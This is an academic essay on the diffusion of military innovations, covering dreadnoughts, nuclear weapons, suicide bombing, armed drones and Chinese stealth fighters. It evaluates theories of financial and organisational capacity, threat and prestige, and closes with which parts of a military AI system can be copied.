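The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion at 1940s prices and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, so Horowitz rates nuclear weapons high in financial intensity. He rates their organisational demands as low because even a crude weapon is so destructive that a state gains a great deal without changing how it fights. He also points out that a state can spread its investment over many years and still end up with a significant capability, whereas half a battlefleet would not give it one.

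The theory predicts that nuclear weapons will spread slowly, limited by wealth, and that poorer states will acquire them as the knowledge spreads and the price falls. The order of adoption is roughly as expected. The United States had the bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel followed in about 1967 without announcing it. India tested a device in 1974, South Africa had a weapon by about 1980 and later dismantled its arsenal, Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. In all, ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them.

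The timing fits less well. The first five adoptions took 19 years and the next five took 42, even though the technology became easier to obtain, and no new state has tested a nuclear weapon since 2006. If falling costs had been the main influence, diffusion should have accelerated.

Politics explains much of the slowdown. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and accepts inspections. Security guarantees also reduced demand. West Germany and Japan had the money and the engineers to build nuclear weapons, but both were under American protection. South Korea, an example cited in the Yale Review of International Studies, abandoned its weapons programme once the United States extended its nuclear umbrella. Horowitz's theory allows for alliances as a response, but it does not predict which capable states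 will rely on an ally. In the nuclear case, those states outnumber the adopters.

China in 1964, Pakistan and North Korea were all much poorer than dozens of states that never built a bomb. Cost no doubt delayed them, and it probably excluded many other states. Among the states that could afford a bomb, even with difficulty, fear of a particular enemy is a better guide than wealth to which ones built it.

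The low organisational rating is also questionable. It fits a state with a few bombs and an aircraft to drop them. But a force that can survive a surprise attack needs missile crews on permanent alert, submarines on patrol and a reliable way to prevent unauthorised use, and the nuclear powers created new commands for these purposes. A researcher who defined the innovation as that kind of force would rate its organisational demands much higher and count fewer adopters.

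### Suicide bombing

Horowitz applies the theory to suicide bombing, which almost any armed group could afford. His article on non-state actors cites an estimate that the materials for one bomb cost $150. The organisational demands are much greater. Armed groups traditionally trained people to escape capture and withstand interrogation, which is pointless for someone who will die in the attack. A group has to find willing recruits, keep them committed and accept the loss of members whose skills it may need. The Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, selected their attackers from an elite unit. The Palestinian group Hamas began with trained members but later recruited sympathisers and prepared them briefly, which spared its experienced people.

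Hezbollah carried out its first suicide attack in November 1982. Horowitz treats the campaign in Lebanon, especially the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983, as the point when other groups could see what suicide bombing might achieve. His theory predicts that young groups without settled routines will adopt the tactic and that older, successful groups will struggle to do so.

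Some well-known cases fit this pattern. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) names three leading groups of the earlier period: the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA. Among them, only the PLO's largest faction, Fatah, ever adopted suicide bombing, almost two decades after the tactic appeared. The IRA, founded in 1969, organised itself in brigades and battalions like a regular army, and its documents listed the safety of its volunteers among the criteria for a good operation.

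The tactic eventually spread widely, though unevenly. Five groups in Horowitz's data had adopted it by 1990, and about two thirds of all adoptions came between 2002 and 2006. Moghadam, in *Motives for Martyrdom*, counts 1,857 suicide attacks from December 1981 to March 2008. Good Authority reports that the political scientist Benjamin Acosta counts 5,305 attacks by 123 groups up to September 2015. Even so, Alakoc calculates in *When Suicide Kills* that suicide attacks made up only 3 per cent of the terrorist attacks recorded worldwide from 1970 to 2015.

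For his statistical test, Horowitz started with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006. He dropped those that had carried out only one attack or killed nobody, because some of them may barely have existed. That left 233 groups, of which 41 had used suicide bombing. He measured each group's age in years from its founding to 2006. He then used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome.

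Each additional year of a group's age was associated with about 6 per cent lower odds of adopting suicide bombing when age was considered alone. Controlling for the group's motives, region and links to Al Qaeda reduced the figure to about 5 per cent, which was still statistically significant. A strong link to Al Qaeda multiplied the odds roughly sixfold. Nationalist or separatist aims made no significant difference, which counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's theory that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing.

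The effect of a group's age depended on religion. For religiously motivated groups, the estimated probability of adoption was between 50 and 60 per cent in the first five years, falling to 27 per cent by year fifteen and 15 per cent by year twenty-two. For other groups it started below 8 per cent, and age had no significant effect. Horowitz's explanation is that religious ties gave groups a network for passing on know-how that is hard to learn from a distance. In the 1990s, for example, Al Qaeda sent operatives to study with Hezbollah despite the two groups' theological differences.

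That reading is plausible, but it means the statistics support the prediction about age only for religious groups, nearly all of them Islamic. The Tamil Tigers, who were not religiously motivated, carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, more than any other group. Horowitz counts them as young because their insurgency began in 1982 or 1983, but they were founded in 1976, and his own rule is to count a group's age from its founding.

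### The dispute over age and motive

Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalysed the case and concluded that it does not support adoption-capacity theory. One of their objections is that age is the wrong proxy for inflexibility. Christensen's research on disk drives, on which Horowitz draws, is about large firms rather than old ones. Horowitz had suggested in a footnote that size might reduce the chance of adopting a disruptive innovation, but he lacked the data to test it. Gilli and Gilli collected the data, sorting groups into four classes from under 100 members to over 10,000. They found that size had either no effect on adoption or a positive one, depending on the model.

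Their more damaging objection concerns how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted a single year has an age of 23, while one that formed in 2005 has an age of 1, although neither had time to become bureaucratic. The variable therefore measures when a group was founded, and 18 of the 41 adopters were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By then suicide bombing was famous, and some groups may have formed intending to use it.

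They also wanted to separate ability from motive, since Horowitz assumes that every group had an interest in the tactic. They argue that groups turn to suicide attacks when a powerful opponent makes ordinary methods ineffective. They measured this pressure by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the opposing army, and found that groups facing more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt the tactic. Once they included this measure, Horowitz's age variable was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level in seven of nine models. They also found that about 77 per cent of suicide attacks were against security or political targets, which tend to be well protected.

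Horowitz replied in 2015 that his theory draws on a wider body of business research than Christensen's, and that its core prediction concerns whether a group was founded before or after suicide bombing appeared. He ran new models that accounted for when each group stopped operating and left out groups that had disappeared before 1987. He also criticised the alternative measures because tanks have little to do with the police stations and buses that bombers often attack, and the figures on armoured vehicles end in 2001, before the peak of suicide bombing. He objected to the data on size because one class covered everything from 100 to 1,000 members.

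Some of these points are fair. The number of armoured vehicles a state owns is a crude measure of how well it guards its buildings, as Gilli and Gilli concede, although they argue that no better measure exists for so many countries. National totals can also mislead. Britain's army was far better equipped than the IRA, but the IRA did not adopt suicide bombing. In their case studies, Gilli and Gilli look instead at how the balance of forces on the ground changed over time.

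But the reply does not fix the original test. If what matters is whether a group was founded before or after the early 1980s, groups founded in 1985 and 2003 should be equally flexible, yet the regression treats them as 21 and 3 years old. Simply comparing groups founded before and after the tactic appeared is also flawed, because the later groups had more examples to imitate. The statistics therefore show that newer groups adopted suicide bombing more often, but not that they did so because they were less bureaucratic. The histories of Fatah and the IRA are better evidence that bureaucracy mattered, but they are only a few cases, and each has other possible explanations, such as the IRA's fear of alienating its supporters.

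Gilli and Gilli believe that organisational obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare, and dispute only that Horowitz has shown the same for suicide bombing. Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, point to culture instead, arguing that groups from collectivist cultures adopt the tactic more readily. Horowitz acknowledges in his later review of the field, *The Rise and Spread of Suicide Bombing* (2015), that scholars still disagree about what leads groups to adopt or avoid the tactic.

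### What four chosen cases can prove

Horowitz chose cases that differ as much as possible in their financial and organisational demands. He also included navies that built no carriers, states that built no nuclear weapons and the 192 groups in his sample that never used suicide attacks. This is better than studying only famous successes. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) criticised Pape for studying only instances of suicide terrorism, which made his data consistent with almost any view of how occupation affects the risk of such attacks.

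Comparing the four innovations with one another is much less informative. Eight years after each one's debut, eleven states had a dreadnought, three had nuclear weapons and five armed groups had used suicide bombing. These counts are not comparable measures of speed, because perhaps twenty states had any use for a battleship, whereas hundreds of groups could have tried suicide bombing. The innovations also differed in ways unrelated to cost and reorganisation. A world war and then a naval treaty interrupted the building of dreadnoughts, and another treaty restrained nuclear weapons. With only one case for each combination of cost and reorganisation, and none that was both cheap and needed little reorganisation, the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two demands from those of the other differences between the cases.

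Comparisons within a case are more reliable, since the innovation stays the same and only the adopters differ. Three navies could afford carriers but used them differently. Brazil and Germany both had dreadnoughts by 1910, but only Germany had a navy that could use them effectively. These comparisons show that money is not enough and that organisation can make the difference. They cannot show how much each matters, or whether either matters more than a state's fear of its enemies.

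Hindsight affects all four cases, because Horowitz knew how each innovation had spread when he rated its demands. His ratings of "medium" for the dreadnought and "low" for the organisational demands of nuclear weapons are defensible, but so are other ratings that would have produced different predictions. Researchers could avoid this problem by publishing their ratings before the outcome is known, which is still possible for military AI.

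## Why states want to copy: threat, rivalry and prestige

A state that has the money and flexibility to adopt an innovation may still not want it, as West Germany and Japan showed with nuclear weapons. Scholars have proposed three main motives for copying foreign armed forces. A government may fear an enemy, want its forces to look modern, or want machines to do the work of soldiers who are scarce or whose deaths or disloyalty it fears.

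### Threat and the armies of South America

If fear drives copying, the states in most danger should copy first, and they should copy the force with the best record in war. Biddle (2004), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology and Ideas*, writes that realists such as Waltz expect this especially in military matters, where the penalties for falling short are most severe.

The political scientist João Resende-Santos tested this idea on South American armies that copied Prussia's. His *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* (2007) describes Chile as the first country in the region to import the Prussian system wholesale. Chile had just defeated Bolivia and Peru, gaining territory but leaving both neighbours hostile, and it expected a war with Argentina. In 1885 it hired a German mission under Captain Emil Körner. It opened selective academies for officers and sergeants in 1887, bought 100,000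 Mauser rifles in the 1890s and introduced universal military service in 1900.

Chile's rivals soon followed. Peru hired French officers in 1895. Argentina hired a German mission in 1899 and passed a conscription law in 1901. Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009) quotes a review by the historian Andrew Kirkendall, who credits Resende-Santos with showing how far Argentina, Brazil and Chile acted out of fear of one another. Many Argentines distrusted Germany because of its close ties to Chile, but their army hired Germans anyway, which is hard to explain by admiration alone.

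Brazil was the slowest of the three, although its first two presidents after 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was. Civilians had long distrusted the military, and the governments of Brazil's states were strong enough to block compulsory service. Brazil could still buy weapons, including several hundred thousand Mausers. Taliaferro (2006) argues more generally in *State building for future wars* that a threatened state's response depends on how much it can extract from its society, which depends on its institutions, nationalism and ideology.

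Chile copied the whole Prussian military system when it could have bought only the rifles. Resende-Santos, as summarised in Laksmana's *Imitation Game* (2019), argues that copying is the quickest and most dependable way to gain power against an outside threat. The Chilean government could not easily tell which part of the Prussian system had beaten France in 1870. The parts also depended on one another. Conscription builds a reserve of trained men, but the reserve is of little use without a general staff that can mobilise it, and the staff needs well-schooled officers. Few armies in the region had the expertise to design their own version. In 1893 Argentina's war ministry reported that only 30 of its roughly 1,400 army officers had graduated from a military academy or received advanced training.

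Chile was unusual, though, because most South American armies combined ideas from several European countries. Bolivia, for example, hired a French mission in 1905 and a German one in 1910. By the time Peru chose France, which had lost to Prussia in 1871, the French had copied much of the Prussian system, so Peru's choice does not clearly contradict the idea that states copy winners.

Governments also had enemies at home. Between 1830 and 1899, South America averaged 45 active revolts per decade involving at least 500 rebels each. In the next three decades, after most armies had reformed, the average was 21. A president worried about rebels would have wanted a better army even without a hostile neighbour. Laksmana complains that threat-based theories often use evidence from states already engaged in hostilities, where several explanations predict the same reforms.

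### Prestige and the look of a modern army

According to the argument from norms, officers and politicians share ideas about what a proper army looks like, and they copy the most respected model. Laksmana explains that, if so, states would adopt the most socially acceptable model even without evidence that it works, because doing so helps their reputation. The best evidence for this argument would be a state that copied something poorly suited to the threats it faces.

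The political scientist Theo Farrell found such a case in Ireland. Irish guerrillas had fought Britain to a settlement in 1921, and Britain remained the country most able to invade. An army planning for that danger might have prepared for another guerrilla war, but the new state built a small conventional army modelled on Britain's, which could not have stopped a British invasion. Farrell argues that this happened because its officers had absorbed an international idea of what professional soldiers do.

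The Irish army could hardly afford this model. By the 1930s Ireland was spending about £1.5 million a year on defence, and only some 5 per cent of that went on weapons and similar stores, according to North Strand Bombing's *The Irish Army During the Emergency*. That left about £75,000 a year to equip a conventional force.

Farrell is persuasive about the mismatch, but norms are not its only possible cause. The army had just fought guerrillas for the government in a civil war, and a regular force suits a government whose most dangerous armed opponents are its own citizens. British equipment and manuals were also the easiest to obtain, so the army may have copied Britain as much for convenience as out of respect.

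Emily Goldman, another political scientist, has studied Ottoman reform as a case of copying from the West. In *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) she writes that new practices spread through demonstrations by innovating states and through social networks that cross borders. The Ottomans saw many such demonstrations, mostly in their defeats by Russia and Austria. Sultan Selim III began training infantry on European lines in the 1790s, but the Janissaries, the empire's old standing infantry, overthrew him in 1807. Mahmud II destroyed the Janissary corps in 1826, put his new troops into European-style uniforms and later brought in Prussian advisers.

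The young Helmuth von Moltke was one of those advisers from 1835. Prussia had not yet won the wars that made its army famous, so the Ottomans were not simply copying the most successful force of the day. Unlike Russia or Austria, Prussia also had no designs on Ottoman territory, so its officers were safer to invite. Fear of the great powers explains why the sultan wanted reform, and perhaps also why he avoided the most obvious teachers.

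The long delay before 1826 does not show that earlier sultans lacked a motive. Burak Kadercan, in *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation*, attributes the empire's earlier failure to keep up with Europe partly to a standing army that could block reforms against its interests. European rulers faced no comparable opposition. The historian Virginia Aksan, in *Islam-Christian Transfers of Military Technology, 1730–1918*, doubts that "transfer" is the right word and prefers to call the process a cultural conversation. She also notes that historians know few details about the reforms or the people responsible for them, which is a good reason to be cautious about motives.

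Contact with foreign officers may spread a military model, but it has much less effect if the people who learned the model never get to command. Laksmana compares Indonesia during the Cold War with Japan between 1868 and 1912. Indonesia employed thousands of American-trained officers, yet only about 16 per cent of 677 army generals had any American education or training, and having it did not help an officer's career. In Japan, about half of 684 generals and admirals had a background in Western studies, which made promotion to the highest ranks more likely. Japan remade its forces on Western lines, while Indonesia changed little.

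### Labour, casualties and loyalty

Military AI appeals to governments that are short of soldiers. Horowitz points out that AI can reduce the number of people needed to operate tanks, planes and ships, including remote operators. A rich country with few young adults should therefore want military AI more than a populous one facing the same enemy. But a system saves personnel only if it needs fewer people in total, and a remotely flown drone still needs a pilot, mechanics and analysts.

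Democracies have a further incentive, because voters may punish leaders for casualties. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century* argues that drones make it easier for leaders to use force by removing the risk to pilots, and that this makes democracies in particular more likely to strike suspected militants. Losing a drone also puts less pressure on a leader to retaliate than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth $130 million, and President Trump called off air strikes, saying they would not be proportionate.

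An autocrat may worry more about the army itself. South American officers and officials mounted 66 major coup attempts between 1830 and 1929, and about 71 per cent of them overthrew the government. Stronger armies put down rebels who were not part of the state, but coups remained common. A ruler who fears a coup might well prefer machines to more troops, for use against protesters as well as enemies. But the machines need operators. A ruler who replaces a large army with a small technical staff has fewer people to watch, though each of them has more power.

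If both arguments are right, democracies and firm autocracies should each want uncrewed weapons more than the regimes in between.

### What the drone statistics show

Armed drones let researchers test these explanations on many more countries than the historical cases do. For *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset on the spread of military drones. They found that countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes, which fits the arguments about casualties and loyalty. Technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated models.

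Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no significant effect from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. Security threats also mattered, and states that sought status were more likely to pursue armed drones.

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs article reprinted by Al Majalla, gives the counts and attributes the change after 2010 to China becoming a seller.

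| Armed drones | Count |
|---|---|
| States that had them before 2011 | 3 (United States, United Kingdom, Israel) |
| States that obtained them, 2011–2019 | 18 |
| Of those, states that bought from China | 11 |
| Of China's buyers, non-democracies when they first acquired them | 9 |
| States to which the United States exported them, 2011–2019 | 1 (France) |

Over those nine years, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones. The United States had limited its exports of armed drones largely because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement that restricted exports of systems able to carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometres. China was not a member and said its export models fell just below those limits. It also put fewer conditions on how buyers used them.

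The eightfold difference is therefore weak evidence that autocrats want drones more, because it mostly shows what they could buy once a willing seller appeared. If distrust of their own troops were a strong motive, non-democracies should also have tried harder than democracies before 2011, and the study finds no significant sign of that. But a government that expected every seller to refuse might not have tried. Only three states owned armed drones before 2011, so there are also very few successes to analyse from that period.

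The two studies' apparent disagreement about regime type may come from their different comparisons. The earlier study separates autocracies from mixed regimes, while the later one compares democracies with non-democracies. If autocracies were keen and mixed regimes were not, grouping them together could hide both effects.

The finding on status is the most direct statistical support for the prestige argument, but also the hardest to interpret, because researchers cannot observe a desire for status and must rely on a visible proxy. A force may also obtain a drone without being able to use it. Azerbaijan ordered Turkish Bayraktar TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in combat that autumn. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* suggests that Turkish contractors may have been flying them, given the short interval.

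The drone market has changed since the period these estimates describe. A dataset from CNAS (2024) covers drone transfers up to September 2023, and UAS Vision's *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation* reports that Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier by 2021. All six countries that first acquired military drones in 2022 bought armed TB2s from Turkey. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos cite a count of 40 states using drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018. Non-democracies may no longer have the advantage they had in the 2010s.

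### Telling the motives apart in a military AI programme

Governments nearly always justify new weapons by pointing to a threat, so their speeches are poor evidence of motive. What they buy, when they buy it and how they maintain it are better evidence.

| Evidence | If threat is the main motive | If prestige is the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Follows an attack or an enemy's new capability | Follows announcements by admired states |
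| Choice of system | Answers a particular enemy's methods, even if it is dull | Resembles what leading powers display |
| Model copied | A force that has fought a similar enemy | The force with the highest standing |
| Spending after purchase | Training, spare parts, trials under jamming | Demonstrations and further announcements |

A government that buys out of fear may also maintain its equipment poorly because it has run out of money, so no single row is enough to identify the motive. The evidence for a labour motive is different, because the force puts machines into posts that it can no longer fill.

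South Korea is a useful test case because all three motives are plausible there. In December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed the border, and South Korea failed to shoot any of them down. Its Defence Innovation 4.0 plan, published in March 2023, promised a force built around AI and uncrewed systems, including automated surveillance of the border. It set up a drone operations command in September 2023. In September 2025 the defence ministry announced that it would train 500,000 "drone warriors", conscripts able to fly small drones.

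The border surveillance and the drone command both respond to a particular enemy, and a threatened state would be expected to spend on unglamorous things like teaching conscripts to fly cheap drones. There are also signs that South Korea wanted prestige. Its government aimed to make the country the world's fourth-largest arms exporter by 2027, hosted an international summit on military AI in 2024, and set a target for drone warriors that was larger than its whole force at the time.

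But South Korea has faced the North since the armistice of 1953, so the threat alone cannot explain why the programme began in the 2020s. The shortage of soldiers is more recent. The armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to roughly 450,000, mainly because there were fewer young men to conscript. The shortage best fits the timing of the overall plan, while the North Korean incursion better explains the new command.

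## Why complex weapons are hard to copy

A government that badly wants a rival's weapon may still be unable to make one. Waltz expected competing states to end up with similar weapons, and Horowitz sees the main obstacles as paying for an innovation and reorganising around it. Both more or less assume that a capable state can reproduce the hardware. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*) that this was roughly true in 1900 but no longer is. They think modern weapons are so complex that stealing the plans or taking apart a captured example saves a latecomer much less time and money than it used to.

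### The advantage of coming second

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron thought that countries which industrialised late had an "advantage of backwardness", because they could use technology that others had already paid to develop. Scholars of international relations applied the same reasoning to weapons. A state that copies a weapon does not fund the original research and can avoid designs that the leader tried and abandoned. It may overtake the leader by spending the savings on improvements.

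Gilli and Gilli reply that copying is cheaper than inventing only under certain conditions. The copier needs what they call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test ranges, skilled workers and accumulated knowledge needed to turn somebody else's design into a working weapon. The leading state's know-how must also spread easily. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

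### Parts, software and know-how

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new part may interfere with those already there. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 possible pairs of parts, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts, which is slower than the "exponential" growth that Gilli and Gilli describe. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers still have to find the ones that do, often by testing.

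Software has grown even faster. The American F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 stealth fighter 1.7 million and the newer F-35 5.6 million. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) give 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example of a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-22's code would contain about 10,000 defects. Small physical errors matter too, since three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the skin can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

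A century ago, a strong civilian industry gave a state much of the capacity it needed to copy foreign weapons. Car makers in the First World War could switch to making aircraft and tanks, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting work on one. Modern weapons require more specialised equipment. The Soviet Union learned from the spy John Walker how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

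Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning people acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down. An engineer with thirty years' experience may recognise that one design will be easier to manufacture than another but be unable to explain why. The knowledge is spread across large organisations too. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could take only a small part of what they knew to a rival.

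Even the United States has had trouble reproducing its own weapons technology. When it needed more of a material used in its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experienced staff had left. Making the material again took about ten years and more than $90 million. A 2017 study estimated that restarting F-22 production, six years after the government halted it, would cost $10 billion. That figure is a less exact measure of lost knowledge because it also covers replacing tools and finding suppliers.

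### Germany and the Dreadnought

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing Germany's imitation of HMS Dreadnought with China's imitation of the F-22. Germany bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and by 1906 had little more than a decade of experience building modern ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, opposed more capable battleships because their cost might lose him political support. His navy had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but German yards kept working on older designs until late 1905. Tirpitz had also obstructed German research on turbines.

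Germany nevertheless caught up in three to five years, by Gilli and Gilli's count. By 1910–11, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some better than British ones. The German navy used civilian industry to develop better fire-control instruments, which are used to find a target's range and aim at it. When the navy tested its new system against a British rangefinder it had bought, the two performed about equally.

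At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells hit, against 2.3 per cent of German ones. Visibility and drill also affect accuracy, so these figures do not prove that the two sides' equipment was equal, but they suggest that neither side was far behind.

### China and the stealth fighter

China had much more help. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers gained access in 2007, 2009 and 2011 to about fifty terabytes of Pentagon data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, and it assembled Russian fighters under licence. Most of the world's big jet-engine makers set up operations in China.

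The Chinese air force commissioned its J-20 stealth fighter in 2017, about twenty years after the project began. The F-22 had taken about as long. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior, partly because features on its sides and rear made it easier to detect. Its small forward wings, called canards, also made it more visible to radar from the front.

Engines were the clearest weakness of Chinese combat aircraft. Cheung (2011), a specialist in China's defence industry, wrote that Chinese companies had not begun mass-producing their own high-performance jet engines, although they claimed to have mastered developing them a few years earlier. China spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. The engine intended for the J-20 fighter exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three of the four J-20s at an air show in November 2018 flew with Russian engines. Earlier Chinese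 engines, built for a copy of a Russian fighter, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 hours for the original fighter's engines.

Software caused trouble too. A stealthy shape makes an aircraft fly badly, so computers have to correct its flight constantly. Chinese media reported problems with the J-20's flight-control software. In the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, the Gillis blame flight-control software for several fatal accidents involving the J-15, a Chinese carrier fighter. They have little direct evidence about the J-20's radar and data-fusion software, but infer that it must also be behind because it is harder to write than flight-control software. That inference is reasonable but could be wrong.

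Their estimate of what China saved is less convincing. They cite a unit cost of $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, and calculate a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent. In any case, a copier expects to save mainly on research and development, which the price of one aircraft may not reflect.

Gilli and Gilli's comparison of China with Germany is also flawed, because China started from much further behind. They treat China as the country that should have found copying easier, partly because its economy grew by 3,092 per cent from 1991 to 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 per cent from 1890 to 1916. But growth that fast is possible only from a low starting point. In the 1990s, China's experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, whereas Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading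 makers of steel and chemicals. Japan is a better example for their argument. It was rich, technically advanced and had worked with American arms makers for decades, yet its F-2 fighter cost at least twice as much as the American F-16C it was based on and was no better.

### Licences, sales and the choice of cases

*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in the same journal, with the Gillis replying to Horowitz and Pasandideh. In their original article, the Gillis had criticised Horowitz for writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and that military technology could become increasingly "lootable". The Gillis' argument and Horowitz's theory can both be right, because the first concerns making a weapon and the second concerns learning to fight with it. A state that buys a fighter still has to learn to fight with it, while a state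 to which nobody will sell must also overcome the difficulty of making one.

The political scientist Robert Farley raised other objections in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, published in The Diplomat. He argued that Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technologies while stealth required new research, so he was not surprised that the battleship was easier to copy. He thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern equivalent, and noted that China seemed to have mastered them better than stealth.

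The Gillis answered Farley in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day and used turbines and fire-control instruments that were new. The F-22 improved on the stealth, engines and sensors of earlier aircraft. The two cases are therefore more alike than Farley allowed. But with only one case from each period, it is hard to separate the effect of a century of growing complexity from the differences between a ship and an aircraft.

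Farley also argues that politics and law affect how weapons spread. Governments sell arms and share production, but they also block transfers through export controls, patents and treaties. The battleship case supports him, since Dreadnought's armour was made with a process that British firms had licensed from the German company Krupp. So does the Soviet propeller case. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union obtained the milling machines it lacked from Toshiba Machine of Japan and their controls from Kongsberg of Norway, in breach of Western export rules.

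Legal transfers also mattered for China. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to an American congressional commission, calls foreign direct investment China's largest source of technology transfer. The Gillis count such investment as part of China's unusually good access to foreign knowledge, but they say much less about what China might have achieved if Western governments had also been willing to sell it fighters and engines.

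### China's combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The Gillis predicted that China could not catch up at a fraction of the American cost and time, and that it would not easily erode American superiority "any time soon". Neither prediction meant that China would fail. The first has held up better than the second.

The J-20 is now a much stronger aircraft than the one they assessed. In *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a study from the British defence institute RUSI, Justin Bronk estimates that China had about 50 in 2020, when the design was still immature, and about 300 in service by mid-2025. He puts production in late 2025 at around 120 a year and describes the current version as technologically mature. Michael Dahm, an American analyst who studied satellite images of the factory, estimates production at up to 100 a year (FlightGlobal, 2026). Lockheed Martin builds 156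 F-35s a year. Its chief executive said in January 2025 that he did not consider the J-20 equal to the F-35, though he was speaking to investors.

China has also moved ahead in missiles, as Farley's remark about precision weapons would suggest. RUSI finds that its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles outrange their American and European equivalents. In May 2025, Pakistani pilots flying Chinese-built J-10s shot down at least one of India's French-made Rafale fighters with the export version of the PL-15. A pilot with a longer-range missile may be able to fire first even if their aircraft is easier to detect.

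Progress on engines has been slower. In January 2026, the J-20's manufacturer released pictures that show the aircraft with its intended engine, the powerful WS-15, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026). But Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, reports that the upgraded J-20s rehearsing for an air show on 4 December 2026 still had engines from the older WS-10 family. China was therefore still flying front-line J-20s with the older engines nine years after the aircraft entered service. The WS-15 may still have problems, or the air force may consider the latest WS-10s good enough.

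China is now developing designs that are hard to describe as copies. *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (Trevithick, 2026) describes continuing flight tests of the J-36, a large tailless aircraft, while America's next-generation fighter, the F-47, is also still in development. China took roughly 25 years to go from starting the J-20 to mass-producing a mature version, so espionage did not make the process quick. But a country that spends 25 years building fighters gains the tacit knowledge it lacked at the start. It can also hire people who have such knowledge. According to RUSI, significant numbers of experienced former Western aircrew have helped to train Chinese pilots.

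### Which parts of an AI system can be copied

The argument does not apply to AI models in the way it applies to aircraft. A trained model is a file of numbers, and an exact copy will work just like the original on suitable computers. Training stores abilities in that file that no engineer could write down as rules, such as distinguishing a tank from a tractor in a blurred picture. A trained model is therefore an exception to the claim, which Gilli and Gilli quote from the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Someone who steals a model, or downloads one with open weights, can use it without knowing how its developers chose the data or rescued a failing training run, though that knowledge would help in building a better one.

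The equipment and people around an AI model are much harder to copy than the model itself. In 2019, Gilli and Gilli expected states to need heavy investment in many disciplines, and a lot of trial and error, to build AI into weapons. They also wrote that AI could only complement the creativity and intuition of human designers. AI has advanced enormously since then. If it writes and checks more of the software, one of the highest barriers they identified could fall quickly, though armed forces would still have to build the sensors and run the trials.

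A targeting network illustrates the difference. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, one speaker describes the kind of system that American forces have helped Ukraine with, which combines Russian phone records, radio signals, satellite pictures and radar images. Suppose one army steals the image-recognition model from a rival's network of this kind.

| Part of the network | Its job | How the thief can get it |
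|---|---|---|
| Recognition model | Finds vehicles in images | Copies the file exactly |
| Sensors | Supply images and signals | Buys or builds drones, radars and satellites |
| Data | Show what the enemy's equipment looks like now | Steals old collections, but must gather new images itself |
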